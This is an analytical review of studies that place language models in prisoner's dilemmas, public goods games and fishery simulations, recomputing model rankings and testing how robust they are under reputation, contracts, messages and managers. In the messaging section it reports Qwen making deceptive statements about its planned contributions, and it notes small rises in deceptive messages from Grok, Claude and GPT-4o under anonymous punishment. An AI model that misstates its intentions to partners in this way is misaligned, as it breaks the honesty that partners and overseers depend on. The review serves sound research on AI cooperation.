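| Condition | All models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini, reasoning | Gemini, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
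| No institution | 0.072 | 0.111 (3) | 0.085 (5) | 0.133 (2) | 0.143 (1) | −0.132 (6) | 0.090 (4) |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.624 (3) | 0.627 (2) | 0.650 (1) | 0.588 (4) | 0.496 (6) | 0.535 (5) |
| Reputation− | 0.321 | 0.375 (2) | 0.284 (5) | 0.200 (6) | 0.325 (4) | 0.344 (3) | 0.399 (1) |
| Reputation+ | 0.227 | 0.273 (3) | 0.146 (5) | 0.089 (6) | 0.281 (2) | 0.259 (4) | 0.315 (1) |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.863 (2) | 0.868 (1) | 0.853 (3) | 0.760 (4) | 0.243 (6) | 0.583 (5) |
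| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.557 (5) | 1.055 (2) | 1.138 (1) | 0.831 (3) | 0.450 (6) | 0.778 (4) |

The ranks, and the counts and correlations below, are calculations from the published averages and do not appear in the paper.

Gemini without reasoning comes last under both versions of reputation and first with contracts. From Reputation− to contracts, GPT-4o drops from third to last and Qwen from first to fourth. Only the three pairs formed by Qwen, Claude and GPT-4o keep their order between these two conditions. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.77, on a scale from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly opposite ones.

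Twelve pairs also swap order between Reputation− and repetition, so contracts are not the only institution whose ranking differs sharply from reputation's. The rankings under repetition, mediation and contracts are fairly similar, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.83, and the two reputation rankings correlate at 0.83. Every correlation between a reputation ranking and one of the other three is negative, from −0.43 to −0.77. The evidence for a large reversal therefore depends mostly on the reputation results.

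An overall average would hide these differences between conditions. The two versions of Gemini both average 0.51 across the six conditions, although each earns more than the other in three of them. Every model except GPT-4o averages between 0.45 and 0.51, so close that a modest interaction between model and condition can reverse their order.

### Earning more by cooperating less

These rankings measure how much a model earned, and a model can earn less because it cooperates. With no institution, GPT-4o is last in the table and the only model that cooperates much. It averaged 0.722 points in the prisoner's dilemma, less than the 1 point each player gets when both defect.

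The prisoner's dilemma makes it possible to work back from payoffs to cooperation. Cooperating always costs the player 1 point and gives the partner 2. In a single anonymous game, a model's expected payoff is therefore

1 − its own cooperation rate + 2 × its partners' average cooperation rate

The six models averaged 1.097 points, which means they cooperated in 9.7% of moves. Putting this figure and GPT-4o's payoff into the formula gives GPT-4o a cooperation rate of about 47%. The same method gives it about 21% in the public goods game. Both estimates fit Tewolde and colleagues' report that GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games and kept its points about 80% of the time in the public goods game. The other models' estimated rates are close to zero, apart from some noise. A ranking by cooperation would put GPT-4o first at baseline, with the other five almost tied.

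This calculation no longer works for individual models once an institution is in place, because partners may react to what a model does and contracts move points between players. It still works for the group, because the contract payments cancel out. The table gives the group's cooperation rate in per cent. Under repetition and reputation, later rounds count less, as they do in the payoffs.

| Game | None | Repetition | Reputation− | Reputation+ | Mediation | Contracts |
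|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 77 | 41 | 36 | 83 | 84 |
| Public goods | 3 | 33 | 17 | 10 | 47 | 88 |

All five institutions increased cooperation in both games, but only contracts worked about as well with three players as with two. The trust game can't go into this table because the partner's choice doesn't affect the total payoff. The two players together earn 20 points if the investor invests and 8 if it doesn't, so the group could average a perfect 1 on the rescaled measure even if every partner kept the returns.

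The contract scores show another way a model's earnings can fail to reflect how much it cooperated. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated and nobody had paid anybody. The extra points came from payments under the contracts, from defecting against players who cooperated, or from both.

Claude's fifth place with contracts comes almost entirely from the public goods game. It averaged 0.846 points there, with a standard error of 0.624, which is less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed. Two repeats near 1.47 and one near −0.40 would produce those numbers. The figures for Qwen and both versions of Gemini fit one unusually good repeat, and their extra earnings add up to roughly what Claude lost. Most likely, Claude signed one or more contracts that lost it many points in a single repeat. Without the public goods game, Claude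 would rank third with contracts, so its low rank is weak evidence that contracts make it less cooperative than other models.

There is some evidence that the ranking on cooperation itself reverses with mediators. GPT-4o cooperated most at baseline, but Tewolde and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. If delegating counts as the cooperative choice, GPT-4o falls from the top of the group to near the bottom. But a model that doesn't delegate may still cooperate on its own. In the prisoner's dilemma with mediators, Claude averaged 2.083 points, which is possible only if some partners cooperated while Claude, or a mediator acting for it, defected. GPT-4o may have been one of those partners. The paper's charts of how often each model chose each move are a better starting point for a cooperation ranking than its payoff table.

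### Does the reversal hold up?

The reversal needs checking even as a claim about earnings. Tewolde and colleagues warn that three repeats may be too few for significant results in any single combination, so they rely on averages over many combinations. Those averages still have large standard errors. Under Reputation−, Claude scored 0.375 (standard error 0.164) and Gemini without reasoning scored 0.200 (standard error 0.158).

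Those standard errors match the variation between the four games, and much of that variation is common to all the models. Under Reputation−, for example, every model did well in the trust game and scored close to zero in the traveller's dilemma. Comparing two models game by game removes this shared variation, and some differences are then more consistent than the overlapping intervals suggest. Claude and GPT-5.2 each earned more than Gemini run without reasoning in all four games under both versions of reputation, and less in all four games with contracts.

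Most other pairs are less consistent. Between Reputation− and contracts, 12 pairs swap in the prisoner's dilemma, 8 in the public goods game, and 6 in each of the other two games. Two unrelated rankings of six models would differ on 7.5 pairs on average. The combined table, with 12 swaps, therefore overstates how much the ranking changes in most of the games.

A more serious problem appears when the reputation rule changes slightly. Tewolde and colleagues reran the prisoner's dilemma with two or four rounds of history instead of three, and with a 70% or 90% chance of another round instead of 80%. In theory, mutual cooperation is worth sustaining at all these probabilities. The table shows the results for Reputation−, with average points in brackets.

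| Rounds of history | Chance of another round | Highest earner | Lowest earner | Rank of Gemini, no reasoning | Rank of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80% (main experiment) | GPT-4o (1.578) | Gemini, no reasoning (1.125) | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 80% | GPT-5.2 (1.659) | Claude (1.154) | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 80% | GPT-4o (1.582) | GPT-5.2 (1.329) | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 70% | Gemini, no reasoning (1.763) | Claude (1.200) | 1 | 6 |
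| 3 | 90% | Qwen (1.443) | Claude (1.155) | 4 | 6 |

Gemini without reasoning ranked last in the main experiment but first when the chance of another round fell to 70%. Under Reputation+, it again ranked last in the main experiment, but first with two or four rounds of history. It did not rank last in any of the eight altered versions.

These changes are large enough to affect the headline comparison. If the 70% results replace the main prisoner's dilemma results in the Reputation− average, and nothing else changes, the number of pairs that swap with contracts falls from 12 to 5 and the correlation goes from −0.77 to +0.49. With two rounds of history, 8 pairs swap, and with the other two settings, 11 do. The reversal survives some of these changes, but a reader could not have predicted which ones.

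With only three repeats, it is hard to tell whether the models really respond differently to a 70% chance than to an 80% chance. Under reputation, all the models play in one pool and meet in a random order. An early defection becomes part of the record that later partners see, so a few moves can affect many games. The difference between 1.125 and 1.763 for Gemini is several times the reported standard errors, but a standard error from three repeats is unreliable.

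The pool also makes reputation harder to compare with the other institutions. With contracts, a model meets each combination of partners equally often and keeps those partners for the whole game. With reputation, its partners change every round, so the two conditions differ in how players are matched as well as in what information they receive. Random rematching without any histories would be a useful control, because only the histories would differ between it and reputation.

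Gemini without reasoning can do well with a list of past games in its prompt. Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates, so players have no incentive to exploit each other. Gemini averaged 5.000 points under both versions of reputation, and no model averaged more under any institution. Reputation did better than contracts in that game, with group averages of 4.96 under Reputation− and 4.33 under contracts.

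The results also depend on how the researchers built each institution. Tewolde warns in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the experiment compares particular implementations, not whole families of institutions. Contracts and mediators may have done well because of the vote that selected them, while the reputation systems gave models no way to agree on how to judge a partner's history. Tewolde also suggests that contracts may be easier for models to understand.

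### When successful models spread

All the rankings so far assume that each model makes up an equal share of the population. In practice, users may switch to the models that earn the most. Tewolde and colleagues simulate this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory in which the models' shares change but the models themselves do not learn or change. The simulation starts with equal shares. At each step, they calculate each model's average payoff against the current population, multiply its share by the exponential of one tenth of that payoff, and rescale the shares to add up to 1. After 1,000 steps, they report what each model would earn against the final population.

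The table shows these payoffs, again with ranks in brackets. Reputation is missing because partners change every round, so no match-up has a fixed payoff.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini, reasoning | Gemini, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No institution | −0.026 (3) | −0.020 (2) | −0.060 (4) | 0.021 (1) | −0.335 (6) | −0.061 (5) |
| Repetition | 0.810 (3) | 0.972 (1) | 0.912 (2) | 0.788 (4) | 0.643 (5) | 0.616 (6) |
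| Mediation | 0.934 (3) | 0.988 (2) | 1.000 (1) | 0.917 (4) | 0.251 (6) | 0.606 (5) |
| Contracts | 0.798 (4) | 0.979 (2) | 0.999 (1) | 0.901 (3) | 0.372 (6) | 0.714 (5) |

With no institution, the population's average payoff falls from 0.072 to 0.021. As GPT-4o disappears, defectors lose the extra points they had been earning from it. Gemini without reasoning drops from second place to fourth. With an institution, models that cooperate with one another instead earn more and spread. The average payoff reaches 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracts.

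The three institutions also produce more similar rankings after selection. The correlations between their rankings rise from 0.54–0.83 to 0.83–0.94. Under all three, the two versions of Gemini rank highest, followed by Claude and GPT-5.2, with Qwen and GPT-4o at the bottom. Some of the earlier differences in rank therefore came from the mix of partners. Individual models can still change rank considerably during selection. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen starts with the second-highest payoff and ends with the second-lowest.

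The payoffs after selection would be more useful to a buyer who expects mostly cooperative partners, while the equal-share results would be more useful to one who expects a mixture of models. Neither ranking shows how a model would behave under reputation, where the largest reversals appeared, once successful models had spread.

### Later experiments

Tewolde's later account of the research programme gives the same averages for the same six models and doesn't mention testing the four institutions on newer ones. The programme's next experiment, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), tests how nine models respond to being told how similar they are to their partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the effect on cooperation rates varied drastically between models. Gemini, Grok and Qwen3-30B cooperated even when the researchers told them only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.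 Because this study reports cooperation rates, it avoids the main problem with the CoopEval rankings, in which a generous model can come last because its partners took advantage of it.

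## Do enforcement and communication help some models and not others?

Enforcement and communication both help some models much more than others. When Seyedin and colleagues let agents in their public goods game send messages, Grok 3's cooperation rate rose from 4.5% to 95%, while GPT-4o's stayed close to 100%. When they also added a manager who could punish and reward, Grok's rate reached 100%. Messages alone produced most of Grok's improvement, though the researchers credit the manager.

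The Hierarchical Game study consists of twelve experiments covering 136 combinations of models and rules, with up to five 20-round games per combination. It also records how much each model gave, so readers can rank the models by how much they cooperated as well as by how much they earned, the measure CoopEval uses.

### Public and private messages

Before deciding what to contribute, each agent could send a public message to everyone, a private message to one other agent, or both, depending on the condition. The messages were not binding. The table covers groups without a manager in which every agent was a copy of the same model. It gives the cooperation rate in per cent, with the average contribution out of 20 tokens in brackets. As before, any contribution above zero counts as cooperation.

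| Model | No messages | Private only | Public only | Public and private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 (10.0) | 100 (16.6) | 100 (20.0) | 100 (19.9) |
| GPT-4o | 99.5 (9.95) | 100 (10.0) | 100 (12.4) | 100 (10.0) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97 (9.7) | 98 (13.5) | 100 (15.1) | 100 (15.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.5 (5.6) | 31.5 (3.3) | 99.5 (15.0) | 93 (18.5) |
| Grok 3 | 4.5 (0.4) | 77.5 (12.2) | 95 (19.0) | 95 (19.0) |
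| Qwen Plus | 0 (0.0) | 15.5 (1.2) | 55.5 (5.3) | 62 (5.7) |

Messages mostly close the gaps between models' cooperation rates. With both kinds of message, every model except Qwen cooperates in 93% to 100% of decisions. Only Grok and Gemini swap places in the ranking, and Grok leads by just two percentage points.

The ranking by contribution changes much more. GPT-4o gave about 10 tokens with or without messages, while Grok gave almost nothing without messages and 19 tokens when both kinds were available. GPT-4o gave 9.5 tokens more than Grok in the first case and 9 fewer in the second. The four models ranked between Claude and Qwen were in the order GPT-4o, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok without messages, and in the reverse order with both kinds.

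Some of those swaps depend on gaps of half a token or less, or on Gemini's silent score, which was twice as high in the Baseline experiment. The swap between Grok and GPT-4o is better supported. In both silent experiments, GPT-4o gave 9.95 tokens and Grok gave at most 1.5, but Grok gave 19 tokens in both conditions with public messages. The cooperation rate doesn't show this reversal because a model that gives half of its tokens every round already scores 100%.

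Private messages on their own had opposite effects on two models. Gemini's cooperation rate fell from 55.5% to 31.5%, while Grok's rose from 4.5% to 77.5%, so Gemini went from 51 points ahead of Grok to 46 points behind. Gemini also led in the Baseline experiment, so the ranking without messages seems reliable, but the ranking with private messages is probably based on only two runs per model.

Seyedin and colleagues suggest that private messages allow side deals and promises that nobody can enforce, whereas public messages create norms. That explanation doesn't fit Gemini or Grok well, because across all the experiments Gemini sent only 4 private messages per 100 decisions and Grok sent 1. If they sent as few in this condition, the messages can hardly explain changes of 24 and 73 points. The instructions may have mattered more. In the silent condition, the prompt includes a sentence saying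 that agents cannot communicate and should decide "based on the game state only", and this sentence is removed when private messages are available.

Qwen cooperated more when messages were allowed, but it also made false statements. With public messages only, 33.5% of its messages about its plans were deceptive, meaning that its stated and actual contributions differed by more than 5 tokens or by more than a quarter of the stated amount. With both kinds of message, the figure was 20.3%. A buyer who cares about honesty as well as contributions would need to measure both.

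### English, numbers and noise

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Start Talking*, compared more kinds of message and ran more games for each. Two copies of one model played each other, and a prompt described each copy as either cooperative or selfish. Before choosing a move, the copies exchanged messages in one of three forms: ordinary English, ten numbers meant as a message, or ten numbers that the prompt told them to make random. In other games, they saw random numbers from an outside program or no messages. Each kind of number came in decimal and hexadecimal versions, which makes eight conditions. The researchers ran 50 one-shot games and 20 ten-round games for each combination of model, game, condition and pair of personalities.

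Messages in English made GPT-4o more cooperative and DeepSeek-V3 less cooperative. In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas between two selfish copies of the same model, GPT-4o never cooperated without messages and cooperated in 14% of decisions with English ones. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in 33% of decisions with English messages, compared with an average of 74% in the other seven conditions. In the final round of the ten-round version, DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in 18% of decisions with English messages and 96% with numeric ones.

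Changing the type of message also reversed the ranking of two models. With English messages, selfish copies of GPT-4o cooperated in 14% of decisions and selfish copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2%. When the copies exchanged decimal numbers instead, Claude cooperated in 53% and GPT-4o in less than 14%. Each figure comes from 50 separate single-round games, so these results avoid the dependence between rounds that weakens the Hierarchical Game results.

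The 13 differences that Buscemi and colleagues tested all remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. However, they chose those 13 to support the main claims in the text, and the correction doesn't account for the many other comparisons the experiment allowed. Differences as large as Claude's 51 points would remain significant under a much stricter correction.

The conditions differ in more than the type of message. The English prompt tells agents to treat the scenario as a real situation and to be convincing, and the prompt for numbers doesn't. A selfish character told to be convincing may argue for defecting. In one example, a selfish copy of GPT-4o told its partner that both should defect "for obvious reasons". An English message that only stated the sender's planned move might have had a different effect.

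Models do react to numbers they receive. In one-shot games where the sender meant the numbers as a message, the receiver's move depended on them in 21 of the 60 combinations that the researchers could test. When an outside program generated the numbers, this happened in none of 53. But even meaningless numbers can change the overall cooperation rate. Two cooperative copies of Mistral Large cooperated in 59% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas when they saw outside random numbers, compared with 95% in the comparison conditions. If a study compared messages with silence, such a change would look like an effect of communication. Meaningless text of a similar length would be a better comparison than silence.

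### Adding a manager

In the Hierarchical Game, the manager sees what each agent contributed, while the workers see only the total. In each round the manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and 10 on rewards. Each punishment token takes 3 from the target, each reward token adds 3, and the manager's earnings fall by the amount spent. Depending on the version, one agent is the manager throughout, the agents elect a manager every five rounds, or the role passes to the next agent each round.

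Seyedin and colleagues compare these groups with the Baseline experiment, which allowed no messages. The groups with a manager could also send public and private messages, so they differed from Baseline in two ways. The table therefore also includes groups with messages but no manager. It again gives cooperation rates in per cent, with average contributions in brackets.

| Model | Neither | Messages only | Messages and manager |
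|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 (10.0) | 100 (19.9) | 96–100 (16.4) |
| GPT-4o | 99.7 (9.95) | 100 (10.0) | 96–100 (14.8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 (12.0) | 93 (18.5) | 96–100 (19.8) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64 (8.4) | 100 (15.1) | 96–100 (15.0) |
| Grok 3 | 16 (1.5) | 95 (19.0) | 100 (18.9) |
| Qwen Plus | 0 (0.0) | 62 (5.7) | 56–76 (–) |

The last column combines three experiments. Grok's and Qwen's rates cover all three types of manager. The range for the other four models comes from games with an elected manager in which the prompt also described the other players. The contribution figures, which are missing for Qwen, come from games in which the elected manager paid 3 tokens a round to hold the role.

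Grok gained 84 points between the first and last columns, 79 of them with messages alone. Qwen's rate with a manager was between 6 points lower and 14 points higher than with messages alone, depending on the type of manager. These numbers don't support the conclusion that enforcement made Grok cooperative. It might have done so in a group without messages, but none of the twelve experiments included a manager without messages.

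Qwen's result is also hard to reproduce. In another set of games, Qwen again played under an elected manager and with messages, but the prompt included a sentence describing the other players. It cooperated in 88.5% of decisions with one description and 96.5% with another. Either the extra sentence adds at least 12 points to Qwen's score, or the score varies a lot between runs.

The average contributions show an effect of the manager that the rates don't. Adding a manager to groups that already had messages raised GPT-4o's average contribution by about 5 tokens and lowered Claude's by 3.5, but changed Grok's and DeepSeek's by only 0.1. Among the five models with data, Claude fell from first place to third, behind Gemini and Grok. When the researchers raised the cost of the manager role from 3 tokens to 5, every average stayed within one token of its earlier value, so these contributions are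 at least repeatable. But the cost itself could have influenced them, so a free manager might have had a different effect.

Mixed-model groups provide a cleaner test, because the researchers ran each group with and without an elected manager and allowed messages both times. They formed six groups of five by leaving out one model at a time. With a manager, every group cooperated in 99–100% of decisions. Without one, the group that left out Qwen still cooperated in 99.5%, but the five groups that included Qwen fell to between 80.5% and 90%. The rate would be 80% if one agent in five never contributed and the others always did, so a manager may matter mainly for one member of each of those five groups.

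Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group without a manager can keep one defector in check but not two, counting Qwen and Grok as the defectors. But in one of their own groups, which left out Grok, Qwen was the only defector and the group still fell to 85.5%. A group of four Claude agents and one Qwen stayed at 99.5%. The identity of the other four agents seems to matter more than the number of defectors. It also makes a large difference to how much Qwen gives. Qwen gave nothing in groups of its own copies without messages, but nearly all its tokens in a group with four Claude agents and messages.

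### Good contributors and good managers

A model that contributes reliably does not necessarily manage well. GPT-4o cooperated in nearly every decision at baseline, but groups with an elected GPT-4o manager earned 270 tokens per agent above their starting balance, fifth of the six models. Grok contributed in only 16% of baseline decisions, but groups with an elected Grok manager earned 310. Claude's groups earned the most, at 334, and Qwen's the least, at 230.

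Grok's groups earned more than Gemini's when one agent kept the role of manager throughout (330 to 323), but less when the manager was elected (310 to 328) or rotated (309 to 326). This contradicts the statement by Seyedin and colleagues that the order of the managers was the same under every rule.

In all these games the manager led copies of itself, so the scores reflect both how well a model manages and how it behaves as a worker. To separate the two, the researchers put one model in charge of four workers from another, with two trials for each of six pairings. Qwen workers cooperated in 91–95% of decisions under Claude, Grok or GPT-4o. They gave an average of 18.4 tokens under Claude and 19.0 under Grok, but only 13.4 under GPT-4o, so GPT-4o still looks like a weaker manager than Grok with the same workers. Claude workers gave 19.9 tokens under Grok and 10.0 under Qwen.

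The published table lists no punishments or rewards by the managers in these pairings, but this may be an error, because the groups' earnings in the same table seem too high to have come from contributions alone.

Most models offered more private deals when the manager was paid. Without pay, Claude made 20 offers per 100 decisions, Qwen made 12 and the other models made none. With a salary of 5 tokens a round, Qwen made 26, Claude 23.8, Gemini 7.2, DeepSeek 4.2 and Grok 1.4, while GPT-4o still made none. Seyedin and colleagues describe this as trading favours for votes, but they used a classifier to sort the messages, and nobody checked its categories against human judgement. Some of the published examples only propose that both agents contribute more.

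Making punishment anonymous had a smaller effect. Grok's share of deceptive messages rose from zero to 4.3%, Claude's from zero to 2% and GPT-4o's from zero to 2.4%, while Qwen's stayed at about 21%. Elections rarely removed the incumbent, who won all 27 elections among copies of one model and 44 of the 48 in mixed groups.

### When models choose their own rules

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let the models choose which rules they played under, whereas researchers made that choice in the experiments described so far. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy joined either a group that allowed punishment and rewards or one that didn't, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pool. In the group with sanctions, each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target, and each token spent on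 a reward gave the recipient 1. The copies couldn't send messages, and the prompt gave them no goal.

The table shows each model's average contribution, how often its copies joined the sanctioning group, and how often they contributed 5 tokens or fewer, which the researchers call free riding. The last column describes the pattern over the 15 rounds.

| Model | Tokens contributed | Joined sanctioning group (%) | Free riding (%) | Pattern |
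|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6 | 0 | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9 | 0 | Increasingly cooperative |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5 | 0 | Increasingly cooperative |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5 | 0 | Increasingly cooperative |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70.5 | 29.5 | Unstable |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100 | 0 | No change |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9 | 7.2 | No change |
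| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6 | 51.4 | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0 | 69.3 | Increasingly defecting |

The o1 and o3-mini models, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, contributed less than the other four. "Low", "medium" and "high" refer to how much reasoning the researchers requested. Most rows average five runs, but o1-preview and o3-mini at its highest setting had only one run each, which is weak evidence for calling a model unstable. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and all the reasoning models are from OpenAI.

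Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that the models which joined the sanctioning group more often also tended to do better, but this doesn't mean sanctions made them cooperate. Suppose half the copies of a model always give 18 tokens and prefer the sanctioning group, and the other half always give 4 and avoid it. The sanctioning group would average 14 tokens more than the other group, even though sanctions hadn't changed any copy's behaviour.

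o1-mini looks like the least cooperative model in the table, but its copies would produce the same average of 5.4 tokens if they gave about 19 whenever they were in the sanctioning group and nothing otherwise. In that case, o1-mini might rank at the top if a researcher placed every copy in the sanctioning group. The published averages don't separate the two groups, so they can't rule this out. The paper quotes a copy of o1-mini that gave the lack of any mechanism to enforce cooperation as a reason to contribute nothing.

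GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, contributed without sanctions. Its copies gave at least 15 tokens in 83% of decisions but joined the sanctioning group in only 59%. Even if they gave that much in every decision inside the group, they must also have done so in about 60% of decisions outside it. o3-mini at its medium setting always joined the sanctioning group but gave only 11 tokens on average, so the option of sanctions didn't raise its contributions.

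Letting copies choose their group also changes how much they lose by contributing. The researchers multiplied each group's pool by 1.6 and divided it among the members. Each token returned 0.23 to its giver when all seven copies were in one group, and 0.8 when the group had two members. A copy alone in its group got back 1.6 tokens for each one it put in, so it gained by contributing everything. Copies in unpopular groups therefore faced a weaker dilemma, or none. Assigning copies to groups at random and keeping the group sizes equal would solve both problems.

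The models that joined the sanctioning group mostly rewarded others rather than punishing them. The researchers based their game on a human experiment in which participants punished 1.66 times for every reward, while the models punished between 0 and 0.88 times. Adding the option to punish may therefore do little for a group of models that rarely uses it.

### Punishment without a gain

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) assigned the rule instead of letting the models choose it. He used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Groups of four played ten rounds with 20 tokens each and the same returns as in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. In one condition, players could then pay 1 token to remove 3 from another player as punishment. The table shows the average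 contribution in the final round.

| Condition | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 9.78 | 12.99 | 11.45 | 15.56 | 12.47 | 8.01 |
| With punishment | 9.53 | 10.79 | 9.12 | 13.59 | 10.29 | 7.50 |
| Change | −0.25 | −2.20 | −2.32 | −1.97 | −2.18 | −0.51 |

With punishment, contributions fell slightly at every model size, whereas in comparable human experiments punishment raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. In the ranking of the six models, only the 0.5B and 3B versions swapped places, and they differed by just 0.4 tokens with punishment.

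The models often punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, players who had contributed more received more punishment, and only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. Humans sometimes punish generous players too, often to retaliate, but Teo found almost no link among the models between being punished in one round and punishing others in the next.

The sanction's label affected contributions as much as the sanction itself. The results above use the word "deduction". When Teo changed it to "fee", "points" or "punishment" and kept the costs the same, the 14B model's final contribution ranged from 5.9 to 10.7 tokens. The small decrease for the 7B model also depends on the word, since with "fee" it gave 16.0 tokens, slightly more than without any sanction.

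The software may have weakened the punishment, because models answered in free text and the program recorded zero when it couldn't find a number in the reply. Teo notes that the recorded amounts are therefore a minimum. He argues that the errors barely affect his results on who received punishment, but if they occur at random, the extra zeros also make patterns in who received it look weaker than they are.

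The prompts may have a more serious problem. In Teo's appendix, the instructions for deciding how much to contribute don't mention punishment. Only a later prompt, sent after everyone has contributed, explains that players can now punish one another. If the appendix is complete, a player choosing its contribution could have noticed punishment only through lower earnings in earlier rounds. A threat of punishment can work only if players know about it in advance, as Fehr and Gächter's students did. Researchers should repeat the experiment with the rule in the first prompt before concluding that punishment doesn't motivate these models.

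### Taking back the catch

A different kind of enforcement helped all four model families in *Restitution Over Deterrence*, a 2026 study of a shared fishery. The agents catch fish from a common stock that can recover only if they leave enough behind. When the researchers introduced one greedy outsider, groups that had cooperated collapsed within two or three rounds, and social pressure didn't prevent it. The researchers then let the agents vote to return the outsider's catch to the stock immediately, which improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across the model families, over eight runs with different random seeds.

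Delaying the return or expelling the outsider worked less well than returning the fish immediately. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could partly restrain the outsider by talking to it, so they had some protection even without the formal rule. An immediate return puts the fish back whether or not the outsider responds to criticism or the threat of a penalty, whereas Teo's punishment can raise contributions only if the players react to it.

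Improvement factors alone don't show whether the models' ranking changed. A model family that rises from 10 to 43 improves by a factor of 4.3, and one that rises from 30 to 81 improves by a factor of 2.7. But the second stays ahead, and its lead grows from 20 to 38. The study also measures how well a group copes with an outsider, which differs from how much a model contributes when its partners are copies of itself.

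Restitution by majority vote also works only if a majority is willing to vote for it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) used another fishery game, in which groups of five agents could write their own laws as short computer programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them. Five of the eight models did better with laws, and one, Mistral Small 4, did worse. Each model played only five games in each condition, so this is weak evidence that laws affect models differently. The overall gain was also no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests.

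When fish were too scarce to feed everyone, laws made no significant difference. Agents often proposed removing a member to save the rest but almost always voted the proposal down. Rehm varied only the timing of the removal in one such law. When the removal would happen at once, voters saw a preview naming the agent who would have to leave, and the law passed in 8% of votes. When it would happen in a later crisis, the preview named nobody, and the law passed in 55%.

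## Do models respond differently to the length of the game and to facts about their partner?

Models respond differently to both, and the differences can exceed fifty percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperate almost equally often in the ninth round of a ten-round game, but in the tenth Claude cooperates 57% of the time and Gemini never does. Models that otherwise behave alike can also diverge when they are given facts about their partner. In most of these experiments, the same change in the game affects models by different amounts but leaves their ranking the same. The ranking clearly reverses only in the experiment that told each player how similar its partner was.

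### A known last round

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, for a total of 51,906 trials. Ten of the games measured cooperation, and overall cooperation in those ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The prompt told each model how many rounds it would play, and the software randomly chose neutral labels for the moves.

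A player who knows which round is last has a reason to defect in it. In the standard version of Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator earns nothing. A partner playing tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Against this partner, cooperating in all ten rounds earns 30 points. Defecting in all ten earns 14, because the partner defects from the second round on. Defecting in the tenth round alone earns 32, because there is no eleventh round in which the partner can retaliate.

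Players who care only about points and reason backward from the last round would defect in every round. Economists call this reasoning backward induction, and it led to the wrong prediction that Fehr and Gächter's students would contribute nothing. According to Affonso, people still cooperate in about 10% to 20% of final rounds.

The table shows cooperation rates in per cent for nine of the models.

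| Model | Overall | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 56 |
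| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.8 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 616 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 378 |

Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation rate is 1.5 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's in round 9 and 57 points higher in round 10. The two rates change very differently between rounds, but the ranking doesn't reverse because Claude is ahead in both. Gemini 3 Pro cooperates in more than half of all rounds, yet in the final round it cooperates no more often than GPT-5 Nano, which defects in almost every round. Gemini's final-round rate is slightly lower, at 0 of 61 games compared with 2 of 378 (0.5%) for GPT-5 Nano. But a model that cooperated in 1% of final rounds would show no cooperation in 61 games more than half the time, so this reversal isn't evidence of a real difference.

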